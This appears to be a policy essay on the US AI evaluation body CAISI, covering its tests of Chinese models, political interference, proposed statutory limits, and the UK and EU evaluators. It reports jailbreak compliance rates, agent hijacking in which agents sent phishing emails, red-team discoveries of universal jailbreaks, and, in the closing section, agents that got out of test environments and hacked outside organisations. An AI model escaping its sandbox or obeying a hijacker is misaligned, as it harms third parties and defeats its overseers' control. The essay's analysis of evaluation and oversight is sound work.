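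According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. With a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents built on it were also 12 times more likely to be hijacked, meaning that they followed instructions an attacker had planted to divert them from the user's task. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details.

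CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. The difference sounds smaller when expressed as rates. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives rates of 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for DeepSeek V3.1, against 2–3% for the American models.

The announcement mixed measurement with policy. Its second paragraph quoted Lutnick, who said the results showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The tests could not show that, because whether a hospital, for example, should use DeepSeek depends on what it wants the model to do, what protections it adds and what the alternatives cost. The tests also covered only one Chinese company, not foreign AI in general. Politicians quickly used the findings. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds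 alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) included a reaction from Representative Darin LaHood, who supported banning DeepSeek from government devices.

Eric Hartford, who develops open models with few restrictions, called CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek "a political hit piece disguised as science". In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he objected that CAISI had left out open models such as Llama and Mistral, used private benchmarks that nobody else could check, and never tested American models for American bias. He also accused it of blurring the difference between using DeepSeek's own service, which sends data to China, and running a downloaded copy, which need not send data anywhere.

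The complaint about bias is sound, because a test that looks only for Chinese government narratives can compare how often models repeat them but cannot show which model is less biased overall. The complaint about open models is weaker because gpt-oss is an open model, though one example is little evidence about open models in general. A downloaded copy of DeepSeek can still obey a hijacker's instructions, so CAISI's security results matter even to users who send nothing to China.

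### Later reports

CAISI's later reports were more restrained in tone and included more results that an advocate for American industry might have preferred to leave out.

| Model and date of report | Results against it | Results in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | 94% compliance with jailbroken requests, against 8% for American models | No favourable test result among the key findings |
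| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | 40% on a hacking benchmark, against 73.5% for GPT-5 | Best of seven models on one mathematics test |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | About eight months behind the American frontier | Cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on 5 of 7 benchmarks |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | 21.4% on a test of exploiting software flaws, against 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview | No publicly known hijacking attack succeeded |

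NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, measured censorship separately by language. The model's answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. These separate figures are more useful to an American buyer than a single ratio would have been.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) explained how CAISI arrived at its eight-month figure. CAISI treated models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of success is 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − δ))). If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. CAISI chose the abilities and difficulties that best fitted its results, then converted the abilities to a points scale. GPT-5.5 got 1,260 points and V4 Pro got 800. GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed more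 than 90% of the time on a task that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving. V4 Pro's ability was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

The estimate depends heavily on which tasks CAISI included. GPT-5.5 beat V4 Pro by more than 30 percentage points on three of the nine benchmarks and by seven or fewer on the other six. Two of the three with large gaps used tasks that are not public. By DeepSeek's own figures, from benchmarks it chose, V4 Pro was level with models only two months old.

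Keeping tasks private stops developers from training models on them, but it also means outsiders cannot check the result. CAISI had committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not have dropped the ones on which DeepSeek did well, but the set could still have favoured American models from the start.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". CAISI's chart showed the gap between the United States and China widening, whereas an index by the independent firm Artificial Analysis showed it roughly constant. The disagreement is a reason for caution about the trend, but it is weak evidence of bias, because unbiased indexes can differ if they weight skills differently. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was often cheaper than its American counterpart, which is evidence against bias. Seven months earlier, it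 had reported the opposite about DeepSeek's prices.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the most careful of these reports. It compares the model with Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro, gives margins of error and contains no advice on whether to use or ban anything. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and about as good as GPT-5.2, which was then around six months old. The model refused most openly malicious hacking requests but refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working exploit.

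CAISI also took steps to be fair to Z.ai. It reproduced some of the company's results to check its setup of the model, and it used the company's recommended prompt for mathematics, without which scores were 5–10% lower. However, the report discloses that CAISI measured the American models' capabilities with some safeguards switched off, as it often does. This favoured those models, because ordinary customers might get less help from them than the scores suggest.

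On 23 July, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute published a joint assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, another Moonshot model (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). Joint work makes political bias harder to hide, because the British testers answer to a different government. But the assessment did not name the American models, so readers cannot easily check the comparison.

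### What CAISI may publish

Accurate reports can still mislead if officials choose which ones the public sees. Transformer reported that in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. Yet the summary of the next report, NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), appeared on 17 July, and the assessment of Kimi K3 followed six days later. Both covered Chinese models, while CAISI's findings on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 remained largely private. In late 2024, by contrast, the institute and its British counterpart had published joint tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

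The officials may have had a security reason for this. Details of how to defeat an American model's safeguards could help criminals, and anyone can already download the Chinese models. But even if every number is right, readers who see the weaknesses of only one country's models will get a distorted picture.

Some supporters of publication also value it because it can be used against China. In June, Republican senator Ted Budd asked two White House officials to let CAISI keep publishing "to the extent possible". He praised CAISI for publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones, so that businesses could avoid "unsafe Chinese platforms" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He also argued that open findings help other researchers, which would apply equally to findings about American models.

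### The removal of Collin Burns

The clearest case of political direction came in April 2026, when the White House removed Collin Burns after four days as director. Transformer attributed the decision partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, Burns's former employer. According to a Ukrainian article, *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026), sources told the Washington Post that officials had pushed Burns out because of that job.

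It is reasonable to worry that a director who recently worked for Anthropic might go easy on its models or hold financial interests in the company. The usual remedy is to make the director sell any shares and stay out of decisions about the former employer. CAISI also does not exclude people who have worked in the industry. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI. If hostility to one company was the real reason for the removal, CAISI's staff had reason to think that their standing could depend on which developers the president liked.

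No published evidence shows that Burns's removal changed a test result. Any effect might be hard to detect, since a cautious successor could avoid tests likely to annoy the White House. Chris Fall, who had held senior science posts in the first Trump administration, replaced Burns and left in July without a public explanation. In November, ABC News reported that CAISI still had no permanent head.

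### The Super Intelligence Force and the White House

The presidential order behind CAISI's autumn renaming is called "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". According to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026), "Super Intelligence" has the same legal definition as "artificial intelligence" for now. The president's science adviser had 60 days to propose an updated definition to Congress.

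The new name is awkward for a measurement agency, although it does not change any test score, because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI that far surpasses people, while under the order the term also covers a simple spam filter. CAISI's web page now uses both terms, with "SI systems" in the mission and "AI evaluations" in the research blog.

On 4 October, President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and the government's dealings with AI companies. Its four leaders are the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a senior official of the Department of War and the head of the federal personnel office. They report to the president and the White House chief of staff, and none comes from NIST or the Commerce Department.

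The administration has not explained how CAISI relates to the force. The known links between CAISI and the White House run through other offices. According to Reuters, the three senior CAISI officials whom the administration planned to move to the White House would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage CAISI. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices.

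An informal arrangement makes it hard to know who is responsible for a finding. If a report on Heron goes to Cairncross before publication and comes out milder, outsiders cannot tell whether an official corrected an error or protected a company. Cairncross's office was one of the two that asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, so the testers' supervisors may want a particular result.

### The case for political control

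CAISI is part of the executive branch, which voters elect a president to direct. A president who thinks Chinese AI is the main danger may reasonably tell a government laboratory to study it. If CAISI's scientists could ignore such instructions, they would be spending public money on priorities that voters had not approved. Their priorities would not be neutral either, since deciding to study biological weapons before job losses involves a judgement about which matters more.

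Assessing foreign rivals is also legitimate work for an evaluator. Government buyers need to know whether a cheap Chinese model will leak their passwords, and American companies have an interest in knowing too. ABC News reported that some people think working closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and money.

This defence justifies political control over what an evaluation body studies, but not over what it finds. The Federation of American Scientists cites an expert panel's view that the best sponsors of government laboratories "set only 'the what'" and let the laboratories decide how to do the research. By that standard, the president may order a comparison of Heron and Egret, but CAISI's scientists should choose the tests and write up the results. The standard is harder to apply when an official picks the rival models for a comparison or delays a report until after a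 trade negotiation, because both decisions can look like management and still determine what readers believe.

### Proposed remedies

A fixed term for the director would be the most direct response to the Burns affair. A five-year term would outlast a presidential term but offer little protection if the president could still end it early. The commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics has a four-year term. President Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, in August 2025, hours after the bureau published weak jobs figures. Congress could also limit the grounds for dismissal, as it did for the National Transportation Safety Board, but the president removed that board's vice-chair in 2025 anyway. A duty to give Congress written reasons for a dismissal would provide less formal protection, though it might be easier to enforce.

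Moving CAISI to another department would expose it to different interests. Transformer noted that the State Department has expertise in diplomacy and the Department of War in military uses of AI. But diplomats would have even more reason to use CAISI's findings in negotiations, and the Department of War has been in a legal fight with Anthropic, whose models CAISI tests. Every department also answers to the same president. A House bill would order a study of moving CAISI out of NIST. That seems wiser than choosing a new parent agency now, particularly because NIST's tradition of careful measurement may help keep CAISI's reports restrained.

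One way to make the body independent is to set it up as a federally funded research centre, which an outside organisation would run under contract. The Federation of American Scientists wants the Commerce Department to sponsor one. Caltech, a university, manages NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory this way. Such a centre could pay more than the civil service and hire faster, though recent ones took about 18 months to set up. A president could not dismiss its director as easily, but the department could still threaten its funding or contract.

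The proposal would not by itself remove the pull towards promotion, because the new laboratory would support American exports as well as evaluate models and help determine which technologies need export controls. Foreign buyers would have as much reason to doubt its comparisons as they have to doubt CAISI's, and American developers might have more reason to fear its tests than CAISI's.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has called for an independent industry body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. Its testers would be more independent of the president but less independent of the companies they test. FINRA's member firms fund it, and an AI body funded the same way would have to report bad results about the companies that paid its staff.

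Congress could address the conflict in CAISI's mission more easily by removing its advocacy role. The Commerce Department's International Trade Administration already promotes American exports, and it could argue against foreign regulation without testing any models. CAISI could keep evaluating Chinese systems, preferably with the British institute or another foreign partner, and politicians could make their case against those systems in a separate statement. This would give CAISI's testers one less reason to hope that Heron wins, though it would not have saved Burns's job.

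## Purpose clauses and limits on the use of findings

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave CAISI its advocacy role in an announcement, and a later secretary could remove or restore it the same way. A statute would be harder to change. Members of both houses of Congress have drafted one, and most of their clauses describe what CAISI is for and what it may not do. Those clauses would not have prevented the restrictions of June 2026, because Lutnick did not use CAISI's powers to impose them.

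### Four kinds of provision

A *purpose clause* states what a body is for. If CAISI's purpose were "to measure the capabilities of AI models", an official who wanted it to lobby against European regulation would have to explain how lobbying helps with measurement. The clause is useful mainly because budget committees, journalists and CAISI's own staff can cite it when they object to such work. A judge may also consult it when another part of the statute is ambiguous.

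A *closed list of functions* names everything the body may do. It is stricter than a purpose clause because it rules out any task not on the list, even one that serves the purpose. If the list begins "CAISI's functions are" and names five tasks, officials cannot add a sixth, but they can if it begins "CAISI's functions include".

A *rule of construction* bars courts and other readers from interpreting a text in certain ways. It stops officials from inferring a power that the text does not state, for example by arguing that a duty to reduce AI misuse implies a power to order companies to fix their models. It does not remove a power that another law grants.

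A *use restriction* limits what people outside the body may do with its findings or the information it collects. One example is the bar on using transport accident reports in damages suits.

Purpose clauses, closed lists and rules of construction define the evaluation body's own job and powers. They do not constrain an official in another agency who already has legal power over a company, because that official does not need the evaluator's permission to use that power. A use restriction applies to the official directly, so it matters most when a different agency imposes the consequence.

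### What NIST's statute allows

CAISI works under NIST's general statute, which already has a purpose clause. Under that clause, which Congress rewrote in 1988, NIST is meant to "enhance the competitiveness of American industry" while remaining the lead national laboratory for measurement. The clause lists public safety last among the things NIST's measurements should support. An official who wanted CAISI to help American companies beat Chinese ones could therefore quote the clause in support.

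NIST's list of functions is open-ended. The U.S. Code's *Establishment, functions, and activities* (2024) lets the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, take "all actions necessary and appropriate" to accomplish the statute's purposes, "including" 13 functions. One is advising government and industry on scientific and technical problems, which would probably cover telling another agency how well Heron can hack. The statute then lists 32 activities, from studying radiation to researching election security. The last item is a catch-all for "other activities similar to those specified".

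NIST is non-regulatory mainly because Congress has not given it power to regulate. The same section contains no general ban on regulation by NIST. Its one express prohibition applies to voluntary guidance on protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. In that work, NIST may not require companies to use particular solutions or products, or to design their technology in a particular way.

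In 2014, Congress also barred federal, state, tribal and local agencies from using information that NIST receives for this cybersecurity work "to regulate the activity of any entity". A power company could thus tell NIST about a weakness in its network without giving its regulator grounds to act. The law preserves any duty to report the same facts directly to a regulator, however, so the company could not avoid that duty by telling NIST first.

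This restriction covers what companies tell NIST but not what NIST writes, so the Federal Trade Commission was free to judge companies by NIST's finished Cybersecurity Framework. That gap is fairly harmless for general guidance but would matter more for CAISI, because its findings are about named products.

### Reports on building failures

NIST also investigates why buildings fail, and its findings could cost owners and builders a great deal in court. *Structural failures* (2024), section 281a of title 15 of the U.S. Code, bars any part of a report from being "admitted as evidence or used" in a lawsuit that seeks damages over something the report mentions. Congress passed the rule in 1985 and in 2002 extended it to investigations by new construction safety teams, whose powers it modelled on those of the National Transportation Safety Board.

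According to NIST's *What is the National Construction Safety Team (NCST) Act?*, these teams can enter a disaster site and subpoena evidence. They must identify the likely technical cause of a failure and recommend changes to building codes, but NIST does not consider fault or negligence. NIST's completed investigations include the collapse of the World Trade Center and a 2003 nightclub fire.

The 2002 law also has a rule of construction, under which nothing in the law gives NIST authority to require anyone to adopt building standards, codes or practices (U.S. Code, *Construction*, 2021). State and local governments decide which codes to adopt (Congressional Research Service, 2021).

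Those governments can still act on NIST's reports. A city can tighten its building code after reading about a collapse, as Congress intended, since the investigations exist to make buildings safer. As with transport accident reports, a similar rule for CAISI would not stop the export-control office from relying on its findings. Section 281a therefore shows that Congress can limit the use of a NIST finding, but it is not a precedent for limiting how another agency uses one.

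Congress added a similar provision to nuclear law in 1961. Under the U.S. Code's *Licensee incident reports as evidence*, the incident reports that nuclear companies must file with their regulator are inadmissible in damages suits over those incidents. The provision is slightly weaker than section 281a because it bars only admission as evidence, not other uses in a suit. The regulator can still use the reports.

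### The Future of AI Innovation Act

Senator Maria Cantwell and colleagues from both parties introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act in April 2024 to give what was then the AI Safety Institute a basis in law. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) contains both the original text and the version a committee substituted for it.

The original gave the institute a three-part mission, which included helping federal agencies adopt AI and promoting innovation in the AI industry. The committee reduced this to a fairly neutral one-sentence purpose clause about helping companies and agencies develop "voluntary best practices for the robust assessment of artificial intelligence systems". But it also loosened the list of functions, changing "are as follows" to "include the following".

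The full Senate did not pass the bill. FastDemocracy's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) lists its last action as placement on the Senate calendar on 18 December 2024, and that Congress ended about two weeks later. Cantwell and Senator Todd Young reintroduced the bill in February 2026, according to the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026). The tracking site PolicyRisk's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists the new bill only as introduced.

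The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) keeps the one-sentence mission but increases the number of functions from 7 to 17. The new functions include listing occupations that should have priority for AI training and examining how the government could use AI to fight fraud. Neither has much to do with assessing AI systems, so the list goes beyond the bill's purpose clause.

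The 2026 bill also directs the head of NIST to form alliances with friendly governments, partly to "advocate for international approaches to governance" of AI that promote innovation. The 2024 versions did not include this task. It belongs to NIST's head, not to CAISI, but CAISI's scientists would still work under an official legally required to promote a position abroad.

Both the 2024 and 2026 bills have a rule of construction denying NIST's director any new "enforcement authority". The bills grant no regulatory or rule-making power, but they do not explicitly deny it.

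The Senate bills come closest to restricting use by limiting access. If a company gives CAISI content and calls it confidential, only the company and CAISI may see it. Other agencies can receive information only in "aggregated, deidentified" form. This would protect the internal test logs of Heron's maker well, since officials at other agencies cannot act on logs they have never seen. But it would be hard to reconcile with CAISI's current agreements, which let experts from other agencies take part in testing. Removing names also achieves little when so few companies build leading models. An official who reads that one of this month's three new models took over a practice network could probably guess which one.

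### H.R. 9363

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), H.R. 9363, would put CAISI into law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bill on 18 June 2026, six days after the export controls on Anthropic, with one Democratic and three Republican co-sponsors. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 on 25 June. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) tracker *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists no later action. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

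The committee put off a decision on funding. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, the bill would authorise $20 million a year. Obernolte called this "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), which the committee adopted and then amended, has the broadest denial of power of the three bills. It gives CAISI's director no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority". But the denial applies only to the director, and only to powers that might come from the same section. The Commerce Secretary, who oversees both CAISI and the export-control office, would keep every existing power.

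The rest of the bill is looser. It has no separate purpose clause and gives CAISI three broad activities: measuring risks to national and economic security, helping companies and agencies exchange information about those risks, and supporting American leadership in AI. The director's list of duties is open-ended because it includes any other action the director "determines necessary" for those activities. The secretary may also study whether CAISI should have "additional authority".

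The bill would let CAISI's director send "assessments and recommendations directly to the National Security Council" and to the White House science office. CAISI could therefore advise the White House to restrict Heron, though it could not do so itself. In June 2026, access to the people around the president seems to have mattered more than CAISI's technical work did, so this permission could have more practical effect than the bill's denial of regulatory power.

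That may be good, because critics have complained that officials ignored CAISI, and a tester with direct access to the White House could tell officials that a bypass was less serious than they feared. But if Congress wants CAISI to assess models without judging whether companies should release them, it should let the director send assessments but not recommendations.

### Whether a test result counts as "information"

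H.R. 9363 also bars federal, state, local and tribal governments from regulating a developer's related activities using information that the developer gave CAISI's director. It is unclear whether the score of 12 successes in 20 attempts falls under this rule.

Heron's maker would argue that the copy of the model it gave CAISI is information, and that the score is simply what CAISI learned from it. The government would reply that CAISI created the score by running its own test. The bill's structure favours the government. One provision lets the director publish any evaluation, while another forbids publishing a developer's information without the developer's consent. If an evaluation counted as the developer's information, the developer could veto publication, and the director would have little discretion over unreleased American models. Heron's maker could answer that the director would still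 have discretion over Chinese models, which CAISI can test without the developer's help. A court could accept either argument, but the government's reading seems more natural.

The restriction has other gaps. It protects the company that supplies information, which may not be the company the information is about. Suppose an investor in Heron's maker discovers a way around Heron's safeguards and tells CAISI, much as Amazon told the White House about Fable 5. The bill would protect the investor from regulation, but not Heron's maker. The word "regulate" probably covers an export licence requirement but not a government buyer's decision to choose a different model.

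The restriction may be too broad because it lacks the sentence in NIST's cybersecurity law that preserves other reporting duties. Without that sentence, a company could give CAISI a damaging fact and then argue that no regulator may use it, even one that learned it independently. Congress could fix this by adding the same sentence here.

The table compares the existing limits with those in the two current bills.

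| Provision | What it protects | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Building failures, 15 U.S.C. 281a | NIST's reports | Any use in a related damages suit |
| Cybersecurity guidance, 15 U.S.C. 272(e) | Information given to NIST | Use by any agency to regulate anyone |
| Nuclear incidents, 42 U.S.C. 2240 | Companies' reports to their regulator | Admission as evidence in a related damages suit |
| Future of AI Innovation Act of 2026 | Content a company calls confidential | Access by anyone except the company and CAISI |
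| H.R. 9363 | Information a developer gives CAISI's director | Publication without consent; use by any government to regulate that developer's related activity |

### Who has proposed what

Most of the people who have written such clauses are members of Congress. Cantwell, Young and their co-sponsors proposed the neutral mission sentence, and Obernolte proposed the text restricting the use of developers' information. Another House bill, H.R. 8516, has a paragraph headed "Purposes". According to the text on the website Bill Sponsor, it would establish CAISI "to ensure continued United States leadership" in AI research and evaluation, which is closer to promotion than the Senate's wording.

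Outside supporters have mostly backed the broader idea of giving an evaluation body a legal basis. In a statement released by the Office of Senator Todd Young, Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, supported the 2026 Senate bill for its research, public data, voluntary standards and safety mechanisms. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI endorsed an earlier House bill to create an AI centre, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024). This was almost two years before the government restricted any of their models.

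H.R. 9363 and the 2024 committee and 2026 versions of the Future of AI Innovation Act do not give CAISI a closed list of functions. They do not expressly limit how other agencies may use CAISI's own findings or keep those findings out of damages suits. They also do not require an agency to disclose that it relied on a finding, or give a developer a right to sue if an agency misuses one. The committee's amendments to H.R. 9363 do not appear to fill these gaps, since they dealt with AI agents, research on explaining how models work, and the automation of AI research.

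### How the clauses would fare in practice

Purpose clauses are weak in court. In *Sturgeon v. Frost* (2019), the Supreme Court observed that a statement of purpose cannot override a statute's operative language. If Congress declared that CAISI existed for neutral measurement and then told it to promote American exports, the export instruction would prevail.

Closed lists are clearer, but few people can enforce them. A company usually needs a concrete injury to sue, and an agency can exceed its list without injuring anyone in particular. Spending limits may be a better check, because agencies may spend appropriations only on the purposes for which Congress provided them, and Congress's auditors can investigate.

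A closed list of particular dangers can also go out of date, and CAISI might need a new law each time a new danger appeared. Congress could avoid this by listing kinds of work instead of subjects. CAISI could then develop methods and test models for any risk, but it could not certify products or campaign against foreign laws.

Courts can read rules of construction narrowly. In the glyphosate case, the Supreme Court's majority read a "shall not be construed" provision more narrowly than the dissenters did. Drafters can reduce this risk by naming the powers they want to rule out.

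Another statute can also override any of these clauses. A disclaimer that covers only "this section", as in the Senate bills, does not affect powers granted elsewhere. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft act would incorporate the 2026 Senate bill and also have CAISI's director license private auditors. For years, some legislators have wanted to attach consequences to NIST's work. The contents list of the U.S. Senate's original *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2023) put NIST's recommendations to agencies in the same title as certification, enforcement and White House oversight of those recommendations.

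A later Congress might override a use restriction without mentioning it. Courts are reluctant to conclude that one statute has silently repealed another, but a phrase such as "notwithstanding any other provision of law" makes it much easier for them to do so. H.R. 9363 uses similar wording to exempt CAISI from ordinary federal pay rules.

A statute offers more protection than an executive order. A president can revoke an order without Congress, and a developer could not enforce the disclaimer in Executive Order 14409 in court.

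### Four clauses applied to Heron

Suppose Congress had passed one short clause of each kind:

- **Purpose clause:** "The purpose of CAISI is to measure the capabilities and risks of AI models."
- **Closed list:** "CAISI may develop test methods, test models and report the results. It may perform no other function."
- **Rule of construction:** "Nothing in this Act shall be construed to authorize CAISI to restrict the release of a model."
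- **Use restriction:** "No agency may restrict a model on the basis of a CAISI finding unless independent evidence confirms the danger."

CAISI tests Heron and reports to the Commerce Secretary that Heron took over the practice network in 12 of 20 attempts. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security then drafts a letter requiring a licence before any foreigner can use Heron.

The purpose clause does not help Heron's maker, because CAISI did measure a capability, and neither does the closed list, because CAISI may report its results. If CAISI had also recommended the licence requirement, the company could object that the list does not include making recommendations, but the bureau could ignore the recommendation and still use the score. The rule of construction is irrelevant because CAISI has not restricted anything; the bureau is using its own power under export law.

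Only the use restriction would stop the bureau from sending the letter without independent evidence. To get that evidence, the bureau might ask the National Security Agency to repeat the test on a more realistic network monitored by defenders. If Heron failed there, the bureau would learn that the original score overstated the danger. But the bureau might instead treat a phone call from a rival company as independent evidence, so the clause should specify what counts.

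Heron's developer would also have to find out what the bureau had relied on. The bureau's letter might be as vague as the June letter to Anthropic and leave out CAISI's finding. The clause would need to require the bureau to give the developer written reasons. It would probably also need to create a right to sue, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual law on judicial review.

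Even this stronger clause would probably not have protected Fable 5. The warning came from Amazon, and officials said they had consulted the National Security Agency, so they did not need a CAISI finding. The clause might not have covered GPT-5.6 either, because OpenAI limited that launch at the government's request, and a court might not treat a request as a restriction.

### Real dangers and the need for candour

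A use restriction could prevent officials from acting on a correct finding. If CAISI found that Heron could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, officials should not have to ignore the finding while they looked for a second opinion. A complete ban on using findings would also defeat much of the point of testing for national security risks.

An emergency exception could deal with this by letting an agency restrict a model immediately based on a CAISI finding. The restriction would expire after 14 days unless independent evidence confirmed the danger. The controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days, so a deadline much longer than that would have little effect in a similar case. A very short deadline could force the government to lift the restriction on a dangerous model before anyone had finished checking it.

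Congress could instead protect only what developers volunteer and let agencies use the findings, which is the more natural reading of H.R. 9363. An engineer could then admit a doubt about Heron's safeguards without a regulator quoting the admission. But CAISI would know from the admission where to look, and an agency could act on whatever CAISI found there. The company's lawyers would foresee this and might still advise the engineer to keep quiet.

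The case for protecting findings as well is stronger for CAISI than for NIST's building investigators, who can subpoena evidence if a company withholds it. CAISI has no such power, so it depends more on companies' willingness to share information. If CAISI had a right to demand models and test records, Congress could let other agencies use more of its findings with less risk that CAISI would lose access to evidence.

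## Bodies that evaluate and regulate, and bodies that only evaluate

How much a statute's limits matter depends on how many of four jobs one organisation does: developing the tests, running them, deciding what a result means for the model, and punishing companies that break the rules. In Britain, a single body does the first two and has no power to do the others. In the European Union, one institution can do all four. Most of the American proposals fall in between, and two would give much of the testing to private auditors.

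### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It designs its own tests and runs them on Inspect, software it released for free public use in 2024. Like CAISI, it can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, and it cannot make the developer act on the results.

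Developers have often acted on them anyway. In 2025, OpenAI let the institute test the safeguards that keep ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping people make biological weapons. It supplied unreleased versions of the safeguards, and versions of the models that would not refuse requests. The testers sent back more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI said some of these led it to change its monitoring software or retrain the classifiers that detect dangerous requests. Anthropic said the same year that British and American government testers had found a universal jailbreak that its detection missed. It restructured its safeguards to block that whole class of attack.

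Safeguards have become harder to bypass. In December 2025, the institute reported that its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, but more than seven hours for another model released six months later. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the institute's reports, because developers also run their own tests and hire private testers.

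Most accounts of these repairs come from the companies, which can choose which ones to describe. The institute also has no remedy if a developer releases a model with known weaknesses. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely in July 2026 even though the institute expected further testing to find more universal jailbreaks.

The institute's findings can be useful without anyone restricting a model or deciding whether its maker has done anything wrong. If the institute learned that Heron had taken over the practice network in 12 of 20 attempts, it could tell the National Cyber Security Centre which weaknesses Heron had exploited. The centre could then advise hospitals and banks to fix those weaknesses before criminals got hold of a similar model.

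British ministers have considered giving the institute a basis in law. In November 2024, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the government would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, putting some distance between its staff and ministers. The government postponed its AI bill and had not introduced one by the end of 2025. Binding agreements would secure the institute's access to models without giving it a say over their release. But companies might insist on narrower agreements if breaking one became unlawful.

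### The European AI Office, step by step

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks from those models, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The AI Office, which enforces these duties, is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. References to the office in the Act legally mean the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. The people who test a model therefore work for the same institution as those who fine its developer.

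Suppose Heron is on sale in Europe. A panel of independent scientists might start the process by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert", though the panel has no power to act on the alert itself. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*, the panel needs reason to suspect either that Heron poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. An alert could do a company real harm, so the panel's rules, published on EUR-Lex, require at least a simple majority to send one.

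The AI Office can then require Heron's maker to hand over documents, such as its own test results. If these don't show whether the company is complying, the office can evaluate Heron after consulting a board of national representatives. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert, according to RGPD's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*. The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate the model and can demand access to it, including its source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. In 2025 the Commission offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside help to develop and run tests.

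If the evaluation raises serious and well-founded concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce that risk. It can also tell the company to restrict Heron, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The company may avoid an order by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

The last step is a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act's rules on general-purpose models, refusing access to a model or giving misleading answers. It must first share its preliminary findings and let the company reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

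The Commission does not have to take every step in order. It can request information without an alert, and it can fine a company without having tested its model.

### The AI Office's first cases

The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Shortly before, OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and attacked other organisations. An OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. The Commission was already discussing the incidents with both companies on 1 August, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026).

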